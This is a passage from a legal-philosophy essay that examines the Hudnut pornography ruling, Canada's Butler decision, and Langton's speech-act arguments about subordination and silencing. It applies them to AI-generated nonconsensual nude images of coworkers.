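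So mental intermediation alone can't be enough to protect speech. The shopkeeper and the neighbour can each trace a particular injury by a short route to a particular speaker. Indianapolis was worried about a gradual change in how millions of men see women, to which thousands of books, films and magazines contributed. Easterbrook's argument is strong against a law aimed at that change, but much weaker against the claim of a woman who can prove that one film led one man to attack her.

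Some speech does harm without changing anyone's opinion. Easterbrook mentioned stolen trade secrets and copyrighted work published without permission, and he accepted that courts may stop or punish both. A company loses its secret when a competitor reads it, whatever the competitor thinks of the company.

The woman whose colleague nudified her photograph is in a similar position. She loses control over who sees a realistic nude version of her body even if her coworkers don't believe the picture is real and their beliefs about women don't change. Some later harms do depend on what they think, for instance if a manager decides that she is no longer suitable for promotion, but the exposure happens as soon as they look. Easterbrook's reason for protecting pornography therefore doesn't cover the core of her complaint. Her colleague could still have a free-speech defence, because a cruel cartoon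 also hurts its target directly and the First Amendment usually protects it. But he would need a different argument from the one that won in *Hudnut*.

### What a new ordinance could have kept

Every claim in the ordinance depended on its definition of pornography, so when the court rejected the definition, the whole law failed. The city asked the judges to save what they could, but Easterbrook replied that cutting words out would not be enough and that rewriting the law was the council's job. He then went through the claims and said what a rewritten law might do. Swygert refused to join this part of the opinion because he thought a court should not give such advice, so this part is guidance from two judges and not a ruling.

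The coercion provision was the easiest to repair. A state may punish anyone who uses force or fraud to make a person perform in any film. Relying on *Ferber*, Easterbrook thought that it might also ban distribution of the result, to remove the incentive for coercion. He imagined someone forcing a politician at gunpoint to endorse a candidate, and supposed that a state could forbid the sale of the film. The Indianapolis ordinance covered coercion only if the finished film was "pornography", so a woman forced into an explicit film that portrayed her as her partner's equal had no claim. Easterbrook suggested that the council could write "any film containing explicit sex" instead, which would have been a better law for women in Marchiano's position.

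**Forcing pornography on someone.** Easterbrook found this claim harder to assess, because some kinds of forcing, such as giving students a text to translate, might themselves be protected speech. The Supreme Court had let householders refuse sexual mail, but it left the decision about what to refuse to them rather than the government. A new version would need a definition of forcing that kept officials from deciding what was offensive.

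**Assault.** Easterbrook thought the assault claim could be saved in principle. The harm would have to flow directly from the material, and the speaker would need some form of intent, as in the law on incitement. He admitted that no plaintiff might ever prove this, and courts had repeatedly rejected such claims, including one against television networks in 1979. But the ordinance already required that "specific pornography" had directly caused the attack, and he was willing to let a state court try to interpret those words narrowly enough. The claim still failed because it relied on the ordinance's definition of pornography. To keep the claim, Indianapolis would have had to extend it to all speech that causes assaults, and publishers of thrillers would have objected.

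He offered no such prospect for the trafficking claim. He also expressed no view on Barker's findings that the ordinance was vague and a prior restraint, because he did not need them to reach his decision.

### How much the Supreme Court's affirmance is worth

On 24 February 1986 the Supreme Court affirmed without an opinion, according to the Encyclopedia of Indianapolis' *American Booksellers Association, Inc. v. Hudnut*. Three justices, Warren Burger, William Rehnquist and Sandra Day O'Connor, would have heard argument first. The case had come to the Court as an appeal of right, a route that Congress mostly abolished in 1988. The Court had to rule on such appeals, and it often did so in a single line.

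A summary affirmance is a decision on the merits that lower courts have to follow, whereas a refusal to hear a case decides nothing. But it has less authority than a full opinion. The Supreme Court explained in *Mandel v. Bradley* (1977) that a summary affirmance endorses only the result, not necessarily the reasoning, and binds lower courts only on the precise questions that the case presented and necessarily decided. The Court also feels freer to depart from a summary ruling than from a full opinion.

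So a city that copied the Indianapolis definition would lose anywhere in the United States. But Easterbrook's reasoning, including his argument about mental intermediation, binds only the federal courts of Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin. The appeals court considering xAI's challenge to Minnesota's law is in a different circuit and may adopt whatever parts of that reasoning it finds persuasive.

Easterbrook objected to the ordinance's definition because it favored one viewpoint, allowing sexual images of women as equals and banning images of women as inferiors. A narrower law that kept this distinction would have failed for the same reason. Media Coalition describes the affirmed ruling as holding the definition "overbroad", which can obscure this objection, because a council can cure overbreadth by covering less.

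### Canada's opposite result

Six years later the Supreme Court of Canada accepted a similar account of pornography's harm and upheld a criminal law. Police had charged Donald Butler, who ran a video shop in Winnipeg, under a provision that made material obscene if its dominant characteristic was the "undue exploitation of sex". Manitoba's appeal court sided with the prosecution, using reasoning close to the argument Indianapolis had lost. It held that the material showed purely physical activity and conveyed no meaning, so freedom of expression did not protect it.

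The argument that obscene material falls outside freedom of expression also failed in Canada. In *R. v. Butler and McCord* (1992), the Supreme Court of Canada held that a court cannot exclude an activity from freedom of expression because of the meaning it conveys, and that the obscenity law did limit expression. But the court upheld the law under section 1 of Canada's Charter of Rights, which allows reasonable limits that the state can justify. It found that avoiding harm to society was important enough to justify a limit, that the law served that aim and restricted expression as little as possible, and that the benefit outweighed the restriction on expression.

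They also defined "undue". Explicit sex with violence would almost always count as undue, and degrading or dehumanising sex would count if the risk of harm was substantial. Other explicit sex would be legal unless children had taken part in making it. A genuine artistic purpose was a defence. Butler got a new trial under these rules.

The evidence was as disputed in the Canadian case as in the Indianapolis one, and both courts deferred to the legislature on it. But the Charter required the Canadian judges to weigh the harm against the speech, while Easterbrook believed that the First Amendment forbade weighing once a law favored one viewpoint. The Canadian categories do favor a viewpoint in his sense, since the same explicit act can be legal or criminal depending on whether the film degrades the woman in it.

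Canadian critics doubted that the judges had found a principle. Crerar, in the *Ottawa Law Review* in the 1990s, called the test "more palliative than principled" and accused the Court of redefining vague words to rescue an old statute. The test still relied on community standards, meaning what Canadians would not tolerate *other* Canadians seeing. Moon noted in the same journal that judges did not need evidence of those standards and could use their own knowledge of public attitudes. A judge who found gay sex degrading could easily assume that other Canadians agreed.

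Human Rights Watch's *A Ruling Inspired by US Anti-Pornography Activists* (1994) argued that this was happening. Authorities had used the decision to prosecute a lesbian magazine and destroy books meant for gay readers, and the organisation concluded that the campaign against pornography had backfired. Defenders of *Butler* answered, correctly, that customs officers had been seizing gay and lesbian books for years before 1992. Little Sisters, a Vancouver bookshop, had gone to court over such seizures in 1990. Their point is a good answer to the charge that *Butler* started the problem, but the prosecution of the magazine came after the decision and relied on it.

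In 2000, the Supreme Court of Canada found that customs officers had discriminated against the bookshop, but it kept the *Butler* test, saying that the test concerned harm, not taste. In 2005, in a case about a group-sex club, the Court stopped using community tolerance to decide what was indecent and considered only harm.

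## Whether an image can itself subordinate: Langton's argument

When Indianapolis argued that pornography was itself the subordination of women, Judge Barker sensed "a certain sleight of hand". Rae Langton's article "Speech Acts and Unspeakable Acts" (1993) is the best-known attempt to defend the claim against that charge. Langton took MacKinnon's claim literally and used a theory of language to explain how a picture could be an act of subordination as well as depict one. Lorna Finlayson noted in *How To Screw Things With Words* (2014) that Langton calls the argument coherent and plausible but does not say that it succeeds.

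### What a speaker does in speaking

The theory comes from the Oxford philosopher J. L. Austin, whose lectures appeared in 1962 as *How to Do Things with Words*. Suppose a manager tells an employee, "You're fired." She utters words with a particular meaning, which Austin called the locutionary act. In saying them she dismisses him. Dismissing is an illocutionary act, something a speaker does in saying something, as are ordering, ranking and refusing. Her words may also frighten him or make his family move house. These are perlocutionary effects, which a speaker brings about by saying something.

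The dismissal does not depend on its effects. If the employee laughs because he has a better offer, he has still lost the job. But the manager needs authority, since a customer who says the same words dismisses nobody. She also needs uptake, which is the hearer's recognition of which illocutionary act the speaker is performing. If the employee thinks she is joking, she will have to try again. Speakers usually intend the acts they perform, though Langton thinks they need not. An officer who means only to advise a soldier may have given an order because of his rank. Dombrovszki (2021) notes in *Pornography and Speech Act Theory* that this is debatable, since one could equally say that the officer gave advice and the soldier misunderstood it.

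Langton relies on two of Austin's categories. In a verdictive, someone delivers an authoritative finding, as a tennis umpire does when calling a fault. In an exercitive, someone grants or removes powers and permissions, as the manager does.

### The argument step by step

1. A speaker can subordinate people in speaking. Langton's clearest case is a legislator in apartheid South Africa who says "Blacks are not permitted to vote" while enacting a law to that effect.
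2. The legislator subordinates black people because he unjustly ranks them as inferior, legitimates discrimination against them and deprives them of a power.
3. Ranking, legitimating and depriving in this way take authority. A drunk who shouts the legislator's sentence in a bar changes nobody's right to vote.
4. Pornography, in MacKinnon's narrow sense, ranks women as sexual objects and legitimates sexual violence against them.
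5. Pornographers have the necessary authority, at least about sex and at least for some audiences.
6. For those audiences, then, pornography subordinates women.

In Langton's view, pornography ranks women by endorsing the degradation it depicts. A documentary or a police report may describe the same assault without endorsing it, and so without subordinating anyone. Her argument that pornography also deprives women of powers relies mostly on silencing, which is a separate claim.

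Langton admits that pornography is a less clear case than the legislator. Its makers may intend only to entertain or earn money, and its viewers disagree about what it does. She offers three reasons to think pornography ranks women: its effects might be easiest to explain that way, some of its audience take it to do so, and it may meet enough of the conditions for a successful act, above all authority.

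The appeal to effects is weak. If some men become readier to excuse rape after watching violent pornography, arousal and repetition could explain it as well as any act of ranking, and MacKinnon herself favoured that sort of explanation. *Contexts and pornography* (Mikkola 2008) repeats an objection to the appeal to audiences from the philosopher Jennifer Saul. The viewers who most clearly take pornography to subordinate women are feminists who oppose it, and pornographers are hardly authorities for them. The argument therefore depends mostly on whether pornographers have authority.

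### Why an effect would not be enough

Easterbrook had already accepted that pornography tends to perpetuate women's subordination. He still ruled against Indianapolis, because the harm came about through pornography's effect on men's minds, and he thought the First Amendment protects speech that works in this way. If Langton had shown only that pornography causes subordination, she would have repeated the city's losing argument.

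The manager, however, ends the employee's job rather than persuading him that he has none. If pornographers lower women's standing that directly, Easterbrook's point about mental intermediation does not answer the charge. The illocutionary claim also depends less on the disputed experiments, and it sets free speech against a right rather than against bad consequences. Someone who refuses to trade free speech against bad consequences may still accept that one person's speech can violate another's right to equality. Wieland (2018), reviewing the collection *Beyond Speech*, described the attraction as letting feminists play the same game as pornography's free-speech defenders.

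In *Is Pornography an Action?*, Stark (1997) argues that MacKinnon's own arguments do not show pornography to be an act of subordination in itself. MacKinnon points out that people do things to women to make pornography, that men use it in a sexual act, and that some of them act on it later. Stark replies that people also perform actions to make and eat a cake, but a cake is not an action. She thinks that each of MacKinnon's points concerns a cause or an effect of pornography, and that only Langton's version of the argument might show that pornography itself subordinates.

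### What sort of authority?

Langton argues that, for men and boys who want to learn which moves in sex are legitimate, pornographers may be more like a tennis umpire, whose call counts in the game, than a spectator, whose shout does not. She treats this as an empirical question. Her argument does not require pornographers to hold an office or have everyone's respect.

MIT OpenCourseWare's lecture notes *Langton's "Speech Acts and Unspeakable Acts"* (2012) suggest the fashion industry as another example of unofficial authority. No law lets a magazine editor decide that skinny jeans are in fashion, but they are if enough of the right people say so. The comparison helps Langton but also shows a weakness in her argument. Being fashionable consists of little more than the approval of influential people, but a woman's standing depends on her employer, the courts, her family, her school and perhaps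 her church, many of which reject what pornography presents. The legal philosopher Leslie Green made this objection in 1998.

Langton's best answer is to limit her claim to particular groups. A school bully can determine who has low status in one dormitory even if every teacher disagrees. Similarly, pornographers might determine how a group of young men ranks women without having any influence on the courts. This claim is coherent, but it is much narrower than the claim that pornography subordinates women in general.

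Local authority also brings viewers' beliefs back into the argument. In *Pornography as Illocutionary Harm*, Ronzoni (2024) accepts Langton's diagnosis and classifies the authority as informal and epistemic: viewers treat pornographers as reliable about what is true of sex. She describes this as a power over viewers' minds. An umpire's fault call counts even if everyone in the stadium saw the ball land in, but a pornographer who presents women as enjoying rape has no such power over a viewer who thinks it is nonsense. Easterbrook could reply that authority which depends on belief is still mental intermediation.

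Weighing a claim is different from letting someone settle the matter for you, as Langton could point out, but believers often let their churches settle matters for them. Stark makes the comparison with religion, noting that Christian teaching has presented women as existing to serve men, that many believers regard its source as the highest authority, and that American law protects the teaching.

### One film, many viewings

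Saul's own objection, from 2006, is that a film is not a speech act, because only an utterance in a context is one and people can use the same recording in many contexts. She imagines Ethel, who lives among people who communicate by written signs. Ethel makes a sign that reads "I do" and in a single week uses it to get married, to agree to return her library books and to confess to a murder. Ethel performs these acts when she holds up the sign, not when she makes it.

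Saul thinks a pornographic film is like the sign. One man may show it to his friends to teach them how to treat women, while a feminist lecturer may show it to students to support MacKinnon's view. So at most some viewings subordinate women, and Saul thinks this is not enough to condemn pornography in general.

Bianchi (2008), in *Indexicals, speech acts and pornography*, replies that the context that counts is the one the author had in mind. In her example, Mr Jones leaves his wife a note at eight in the morning, expecting her home at five: "Meet me in two hours at Cipriani's." If she reads it at nine that evening, he has still invited her for seven, not eleven. By the same reasoning, if a pornographer intends to subordinate women and makes that intention plain, a sympathetic viewer cannot change what he has done. A pornographer's private intention to celebrate women's freedom doesn't count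 either, if nothing in the film would let an audience recognise it.

Bianchi's conclusion depends on pornographers having that intention, and Mikkola doubts that they do, since most of them probably want money. Bianchi suggested that the money is only an effect they hope to achieve by subordinating women. Mikkola answers that subordination could just as well be an effect of trying to make money. She adds that Mr Jones wrote to one person for one occasion, whereas a film-maker does not know whether anyone will watch, or who or where they will be. Mikkola's argument is stronger, at least for commercial films.

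If only particular viewings can subordinate, as Saul argues, blame seems to shift from the producer to the viewer. Friedrich (2020) raises this objection in defence of Langton and extends it to other recorded speech, including online video and text. But releasing a film is also an act in a context. A newspaper publishes a libel once, to a readership it has chosen, and is liable however each reader interprets the story. Saul's argument leaves room to judge the release of a film in the same way, provided that the publisher has the authority Langton's argument requires.

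### Can anyone subordinate by saying so?

The philosopher Louise Antony objected in 2011 that subordinating is not something a speaker can do just in speaking. As Dombrovszki reports it, part of her case is that a picture can mean many things, so it is hard to say which act anyone performs with it. The lines in a pornographic film do not settle this, because an actor who makes a promise on stage has promised nothing. Somebody outside the story, such as the director, would have to announce "I hereby subordinate women!", which directors rarely do. Antony concludes that if a film has a message, viewers infer it, much as people infer what someone is hinting at.

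Two of these points have good answers. A city can forbid cycling by putting up a picture of a crossed-out bicycle, so people can perform definite acts with pictures in the right setting. The missing formula proves little. Holton (2005), in a lecture handout titled *Langton*, observes that nobody says "I hereby threaten you" either, yet threatening is clearly an illocutionary act. The apartheid legislator also subordinated people without using the word "subordinate".

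Jennifer Hornsby, who developed the theory alongside Langton, responded differently. She conceded that pornography is not ordinary communication, because its makers often intend no message and its viewers could seldom name one. She proposed that some acts have force without conveying a proposition, and that pornography acquires its force when people consume it. This preserves the claim that pornography has force, but it makes the connection with Austin much looser, since his examples mostly involve a speaker trying to do something to a hearer.

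A harder version of Antony's objection does not depend on the wording. Subordination includes a status, such as lacking the vote, and a condition, such as being poorer or more likely to suffer violence. A speaker with authority can create the status just by speaking, but not the condition. Even the status needs other people to act on the words. The legislator deprives black citizens of the vote because clerks, police and courts will turn them away, and a parliament in exile that passed the same law would deprive nobody. No comparable body of officials applies a pornographer's ranking, and any men who apply it do so because they have come to share it. Langton can still say that the ranking itself lowers women's status among those men, which seems right, but most of what Dworkin and MacKinnon wanted to stop concerns women's condition.

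### Accounts that need less authority

Mary Kate McGowan tries to explain how speech can subordinate even when the speaker has no special authority. In articles from 2003 onwards, and in her book *Just Words* (2019), she starts from the fact that any move in a rule-governed activity changes what the participants may do next. A chess player who moves a bishop alters her opponent's legal moves without having authority over him. Conversations have rules too, mostly unspoken, and so do wider practices such as the treatment of women at work. In one of her examples, a man tells a male coworker at work about a woman he slept with and uses a degrading word for her, and the coworker plays along. McGowan argues that the remark makes it acceptable, there and then, to demean women. The speaker need not intend or even notice this.

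Ishani Maitra keeps the authority requirement but makes it easier to satisfy. Her article "Subordinating Speech" (2012) considers a man who racially abuses a woman on a subway train while the other passengers say nothing. He holds no office, and nobody has delegated power to him. But people can acquire authority when others let them take it. If friends are planning a hike badly and one of them starts assigning tasks, she is in charge once the rest go along. Maitra suggests that the silent passengers may likewise give the man authority to rank his victim as inferior.

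Both accounts fit everyday abuse better than Langton's umpire example does, but each has a problem. Passengers who keep quiet because they are frightened have not agreed to anything, so it seems wrong to say that they gave the man his authority. Maitra can answer that he has it in practice whatever their reasons, but then whether his act subordinates depends on how brave the other passengers are. McGowan avoids that problem, but if every sexist remark changes what is permissible, a great many people subordinate women every day, and the change is often tiny and gone by the end of the conversation.

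Shiying Li accepts that result in *What Are Oppressive Acts?*, on the Blog of the APA. She proposes that an act is oppressive if it complies with or reinforces social norms or institutions that oppress people, whether or not the agent has authority, intends to oppress or succeeds. A sexist remark to a coworker counts even if she protests and the speaker ends up less sexist than before. Li says that oppressive acts come in degrees and are not all equally blameworthy, and that her account alone settles nothing about legal regulation.

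### From act to law

Stark points out that even if every step of Langton's argument is right, it does not separate pornography from protected speech, because nearly everything anyone says is an illocutionary act, including stating and describing. Austin began by contrasting sentences that do things with sentences that say things, but he spent much of the book showing that the contrast does not hold. A newspaper column is therefore as much an act as a pornographic film is.

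The act a speaker performs might matter, but if ranking women as inferior is the reason for restricting pornography, that reason applies equally to many advertisements, music videos and religious texts that contain no explicit sex. A legislature would have to restrict all of these or find something special about sexual explicitness. MacKinnon proposes that pornography is special because it conditions men through arousal, but this is a claim about causes and makes the illocutionary argument unnecessary. Stark sees a dilemma, because the more convincing the case that words and images subordinate, the harder it is to justify singling out pornography.

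American cases support the same view. Burning a flag is an act, but in 1989 the Supreme Court protected it as expression. In 2006 the Court gave a "White Applicants Only" sign as an example of speech that Congress can make an employer take down, because Congress may ban discrimination in hiring. The sign is part of that discrimination because the employer controls the jobs. A demonstrator who carries the same sign on the street hires and rejects nobody, so the First Amendment would ordinarily protect him.

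Authority matters in law, but a legislator who takes it seriously may not end up banning speech. Ronzoni argues that the trouble with harmful illocutions lies in what certain people have the power to do with their words, and that the remedy is to remove that power. Once the law stops shopkeepers from turning away black customers, a "whites only" sign no longer has any force as a rule, though it may still frighten people off. For pornographers, she thinks, the equivalent is to destroy their credibility as experts on sex, perhaps by exposing them or by regulating how and in what setting people come across their work. She allows that taking someone off the air might occasionally be the only way, but says older liberal arguments for censorship in extreme cases would already cover that. Langton (2026), in *Directive and Empowering Rules for Free Speech*, likewise describes counter-speech that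 contradicts harmful speech and counter-speech that undermines the power that makes it harmful.

None of this refutes the ordinance outright. Langton never claimed that her argument was enough to justify restricting pornography, and MacKinnon wanted to let women sue rather than to ban it. Langton gives a reason to treat the conflict as one between two rights, which Canadian judges could weigh against each other and Easterbrook would not. Her argument adds least where American law already treats words as acts of discrimination, as in hiring or a boss's demand for sex, because the speaker's power there is plain.

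### Who ranks whom in a generated picture?

A reviewer of Langton's book *Sexual Solipsism* asked who the speaker in pornography is supposed to be and what that speaker means to communicate. A generated picture makes the question harder. When the man uploads his colleague's photograph and asks for a nude version, he performs an illocutionary act, a request. The model renders the picture and the company's server delivers it, but nobody at the company has seen the picture or means anything by it. Whether or not the model has intentions, the man does not treat it as an authority on his colleague, because he asked for the picture and knows it is false.

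At this stage it is hard to identify anyone who ranks the depicted woman as inferior. There is no speaker with the authority that Langton's account requires, and there are no bystanders whose silence could supply it, as Maitra's account allows. Li's account might still apply, since a man who generates a nude image of a colleague for his own use complies with a norm that treats women's bodies as available to men.

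When he sends the picture to his coworkers, he is now like Mr Jones, because he has chosen an audience and an occasion. The intended viewing and the actual one are the same, so the dispute about which context matters hardly arises. Whether he ranks her depends on his standing in the office. If he is her supervisor, he may be able to legitimate contempt for her among the people who report to him. If he is her equal, he has no such authority, but he may acquire some if the others laugh and nobody objects. McGowan would say that he has at least made certain remarks about her acceptable in that group chat. On X, Grok replied in public, so the picture reached an audience without the user separately deciding to send it, and the company took part in showing the picture as well as making it.

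All of this assumes that the coworkers go along with him. If they are instead appalled, tell him so and report him, they never grant him the licence Maitra describes, and on McGowan's account they have cancelled his move. The colleague has still lost control over who sees a realistic nude of her, which was the core of her complaint. Subordination often comes with that wrong and makes it worse, but it is a separate wrong.

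It is more doubtful that the man also ranks women as a group. A plain nude of one named person makes no general claim, and he may want to humiliate only her. The company is a better candidate for subordinating them as a group. Unlike a pornographer, it has undisputed authority over what users may do with its service. By offering to undress people, it permits users to do so, and permitting is one of Austin's exercitives. If the people undressed are nearly all women, and the company knows it, one can argue that it has legitimated a practice that degrades them. The company's authority is narrow, because it sets the rules of its own service, not the standing of women elsewhere. A court would also not need Austin to reach the company, because every business decides what to offer customers.

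If the man had nudified a male colleague instead, Langton's account would explain little, because no ranking of men as sexual objects stands behind the picture. Li's test would probably fail for the same reason. Yet the male colleague would have lost the same control over who sees his body. A nudification law that protects any identifiable person covers both victims, and it does not depend on what the picture expresses about women, the issue that led courts to strike down the Indianapolis ordinance.

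## Whether an image can silence

MacKinnon also claimed that the free speech of men silences the free speech of women. Taken literally, this looks false, since pornography does not stop women from speaking and MacKinnon herself published books against it. *Free Speech and Illocution* (Hornsby and Langton 1998) defends a more precise version, in which a woman may say "no" to sex and still fail to refuse, because pornography has led the man to take the word to mean something else.

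### How a "no" can fail

Suppose a woman wants to stop a man's advances. If he covers her mouth or frightens her into saying nothing, Langton calls this locutionary silence. If she says "no" and he knows she is refusing but carries on, she has refused without getting the effect she wanted, which Langton calls perlocutionary frustration. If he hears the word but doesn't recognise it as a refusal, perhaps because he thinks women say "no" as part of the game, Langton calls this illocutionary disablement, which is silencing in the technical sense. Langton thinks refusing requires uptake, meaning that the hearer recognises the refusal, so in this case the woman has not refused.

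Caponetto's *Silencing Speech with Pornography* (2016) explains how pornography might silence women. Some films show a reluctant woman who begins to enjoy being raped. The story makes sense only if the viewer assumes that women fantasise about rape or do not mean their "no", and some viewers may keep assuming this after the film ends.

Langton compares the woman to an actor whose script has him shout "Fire!" When a real fire breaks out and he shouts again, the audience admires his performance. Nobody has forbidden him to warn them, but he can't. According to Dombrovszki, the philosopher Nicole Wyatt objected that an actor who jumped off the stage and ran would soon make himself understood, while nothing a black South African did under apartheid could turn her ballot into a vote. So if pornography silences women, it usually makes refusing harder rather than impossible. That may be bad enough,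 because a frightened woman has little chance to try several ways of explaining herself.

### One free-speech claim against another

If pornography stops women from refusing sex, then women have a free-speech claim too. Making men ignore women's refusals would instead be another harm of the kind Easterbrook refused to weigh against speech. McGowan argues in *On Silencing and Sexual Refusal* that, if women are silenced in this way, even someone who ranks free speech above every other right cannot simply appeal to it to defend the pornographer.

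The silencing argument depends on free speech covering illocutionary acts as well as words. Hornsby and Langton argue that "speech" should mean whatever a correct justification of the right to free speech gives us reason to protect. A government that let dissidents publish anything but convinced the public that all their pamphlets were fiction would ban no words, yet it would interfere with something that makes free speech worth having.

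In her recent work, Langton builds on a distinction the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart drew in 1961. Some rules forbid things, and breaking them may bring a penalty. Others give people powers, such as the power to make a will, and someone who doesn't meet the conditions commits no offence, but the act has no legal effect. In English law until 1991, a wife who said "no" to sex with her husband broke no rule, but her refusal had no legal force because the law held that she had given up the power to refuse by marrying. Langton suspects that social norms can take away that power in the same way. She admits that she still lacks an account of the social rules behind ordinary communication, which is what the argument about pornography most needs.

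Hornsby and Langton treat the ordinance's right to sue as a way for women to defend themselves against silencing, not as censorship.

### If she has not refused, was it rape?

In 1995 the philosopher Daniel Jacobson objected that the theory absurdly excuses the men whose behaviour it was meant to explain. If there is no refusal without uptake, a woman has not refused a man who fails to recognise her "no". Jacobson concluded that, on this account, the man does not rape her if he then has sex with her.

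Hornsby and Langton reply that Jacobson confuses not refusing with consenting. A person plausibly consents only if she intends to, so the man's belief that she consented can never make it true. This seems right, since an unconscious woman refuses nothing, yet sex with her is rape because she has not consented. They add that the silenced woman did refuse in an everyday sense, since she said "no" and meant it. But she could not complete the act of refusing, which in their view takes a hearer who recognises it.

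Wieland raised a harder version in 2007. Suppose pornography creates a convention that "no" means yes in sexual encounters. A man who took a woman's "no" as yes would then have interpreted her correctly, and she would have consented. As Caponetto explains, defenders can avoid this by claiming only that pornography stops "no" from counting as a refusal, not that it turns the word into consent. *Whose Uptake Matters?* allows that under some conditions a hearer can make a woman's "no" an act of consent, but argues that others may still judge that he raped her. This concession seems unnecessary if consent requires the woman to intend it.

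The reply to Jacobson works well wherever the legal test is consent, as in English law, which defines consent as agreeing by choice, with the freedom and capacity to choose. As Dombrovszki notes, the reply works less well under laws that require a woman to refuse explicitly, because a silenced woman might lose her legal protection along with her power to refuse. That is a good reason to change such laws, but it doesn't show that the theory is false.

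For a man to be guilty of rape, many definitions require both that the woman did not consent and that he was at least reckless about whether she did. A theory that pornography leads many men to sincerely misunderstand whether a woman consents could therefore help some of them in court, even though it doesn't change what happened to the woman.

### Does a refusal need uptake?

The philosopher Alexander Bird challenged this premise in 2002, arguing that people perform many illocutionary acts without uptake. A man makes a will when he signs it, even if his family finds it years later. An army can surrender even if the enemy does not realise it. A guest who takes a wedding invitation for a joke has still been invited. Bird also imagined Jacques, an arrogant chef who thinks that diners who decline more food are only being shy. In Bird's view, the diners have still refused, even though Jacques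 doesn't accept it.

In another of Bird's examples, quoted in Grünberg (2011), a burglar sees a sign warning of fierce dogs, assumes it is a bluff and gets bitten. Bird says that the burglar was warned but did not see that the warning was sincere. This is a poor counterexample, because the burglar knew that the sign was a warning and merely disbelieved it. Jacques, too, may recognise that his diners are declining but think they don't mean it. The will is a better case, but the law determines what counts as making one, and nobody needs to be listening.

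The remaining example, the invitation, resembles one of Jacobson's that Hornsby and Langton had already considered. They say that if the guest thinks the invitation reached him by mistake, one might well hold that the host failed to perform the full act of inviting him. Many people will find it more natural to say that he was invited and didn't realise it. Mikkola defended Hornsby and Langton against Bird in *Illocution, silencing and the act of refusal* (2011).

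Bird is probably right about the ordinary meaning of "refuse". But a woman whose "no" is never recognized as a refusal has lost the power to communicate one, even if we say that she refused. Her defenders can accept Bird's definition and still object to that loss, but they then need to show that free speech includes a right to communicate and not only a right to speak.

### Is there a right to be understood?

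The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who was not related to Andrea Dworkin, rejected the silencing argument in essays he wrote in the early 1990s. He argued that free speech does not guarantee circumstances that encourage people to speak, or listeners who understand and respect what they mean. Ridicule discourages creationists and flat-earthers from speaking and makes others less willing to listen to them, but nobody concludes that the state must stop it. The philosopher Alex Davies argued similarly that a lecturer who gives her own view of logic has still said what she thinks, even if her inattentive students believe she is explaining someone else's.

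Dworkin's examples do not quite fit the silencing charge, because people who laugh at a flat-earther understand what he is asserting, so he has lost their respect but not uptake. Davies's lecturer is a closer match, but Caponetto would not count one confused class as silencing. She requires the failure of uptake to be systematic, meaning that it arises from widespread beliefs about a group, and unjust, meaning that it happens because the speaker belongs to that group. Hornsby and Langton can therefore accept that no speaker has a right to an attentive audience, and object only when other people's speech regularly stops a group from being understood.

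Dworkin's objection is harder to answer when it comes to enforcement. A party that persuades voters to hear an opponent's talk of "reform" as code for cuts has also changed how they understand him. If speech could be restricted for that reason, officials would have to decide which influences on interpretation were legitimate. Jacobson (1999), in *Speech and Action*, holds that even the harm an opinion does is not a good reason to censor it, although he allows bans on incitement and harassment.

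Under American law, the First Amendment restrains only the government, so a woman silenced by a pornographer has no First Amendment claim against him. Hornsby and Langton accept that, given American legal history, such a claim would have no chance of succeeding. MacKinnon also argued from equality. When Dworkin called that argument new in his 1993 review of *Only Words*, she complained in a letter to The New York Review of Books that it had been in the ordinance ten years earlier.

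### When the hearer doubts her sincerity or authority

Later philosophers have described cases in which the man knows that the woman is refusing but still misses something about her refusal. McGowan compares refusing to commanding. If a private orders a general to open fire, the general understands him, but the private lacks the authority to give the order. A woman does have authority over her own body, but a man who thinks his wishes settle the matter may not recognise that authority. McGowan concedes that this kind of silencing does not appear to be a free-speech issue.

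In 2014 McGowan added sincerity silencing, in which the man recognises a refusal but thinks the woman is being coy. She counts this as a free-speech violation because a speaker who refuses is also communicating that she means it, and the hearer does not recognise that. Caponetto disagrees, because the man still understands the woman's "no" as a refusal, even if he thinks she is pretending. I think Caponetto is right, since on McGowan's view a jury that disbelieved a truthful witness would have violated her freedom of speech.

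Caponetto adds a case in which the man takes "no" as a line in a script, and so thinks the woman is playing a part rather than refusing or consenting. She does count this as a violation of free speech because, as with the actor and the fire, the act does not reach its audience at all. Her distinctions are a problem for the silencing argument, because the failures that seem most common, in which a man ignores a refusal or decides that the woman doesn't mean it, give the weakest free-speech claim.

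### "That is not me"

Suppose the woman whose colleague nudified her photograph tells her coworkers that the picture is fake, and they don't believe her. They know that she is denying it, so she has secured uptake but lost credibility. If they disbelieve her because they assume that women always deny such things, McGowan could call it sincerity silencing. If they disbelieve her only because the picture looks real, they would have disbelieved a male colleague too, and Caponetto's definition excludes the case. The philosophers Regina Rini and Leah Cohen have a different complaint, that a fake forces its target to issue denials she would rather not have to make.

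Technical silencing is possible here, but it requires unusual hearers. The coworkers might treat her denial as a joke, or as teasing that goes with the picture. In Langton's account, something like this happened to Linda Marchiano, who wrote *Ordeal* to protest her treatment in the pornography industry. People sold and read the book as pornography. A coworker who believes the colleague posed for the picture might also decide that she is sexually available and hear her later "no" to him as flirting. That would be the process Hornsby and Langton describe, though caused by one picture rather than a whole genre.

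Now suppose she closes her social media accounts and turns down a job that would put her in public view. She has been intimidated into not speaking, rather than misunderstood, which is closest to what Langton calls locutionary silence. In one way this supports a stronger free-speech argument than illocutionary silencing does, because the posts she would have written are speech on anyone's definition, and the argument needs no theory of uptake. Dworkin could still say that she has no right to circumstances that encourage her to speak. But unlike the flat-earther, who is ridiculed for his opinions, she faces a sexual picture of herself whatever she says.

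Langton notes that people may not bother to speak if they know their words will not count. A woman may therefore keep quiet because she fears more pictures or because she expects nobody to take a denial seriously, and it can be hard for anyone but her to tell which.

If a woman writes under her photograph that nobody may alter it, and users read this and alter it anyway, they have understood her but ignored her. A law could give her objection legal force by requiring platforms to remove a picture once its subject gives notice. This would be a power-conferring rule in Hart's sense, since her notice would create a duty for the platform, and it would not depend on changing how anyone interprets women.

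### What a court or legislature would need

Langton's closest evidence for technical silencing is a 2013 report on how young people in England understood sexual consent. The researchers gave teenagers fictional scenarios, including one in which three boys raped a 14-year-old girl. Some of the teenagers said that, although she had said no, her clothes were saying yes. One said it was "her fault for wearing that top". Langton takes this to show that a social rule about what counts as consent makes the girl's own words irrelevant.

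The remarks are disturbing, but they don't establish silencing. The teenagers knew that the girl had said no, and they could blame her while still recognising that she refused. The remarks also can't show that pornography taught them to think this way. In *How To Screw Things With Words*, Finlayson sets out the broader objection that rape is not a "sitcom-style case of crossed wires", then defends Langton against it.

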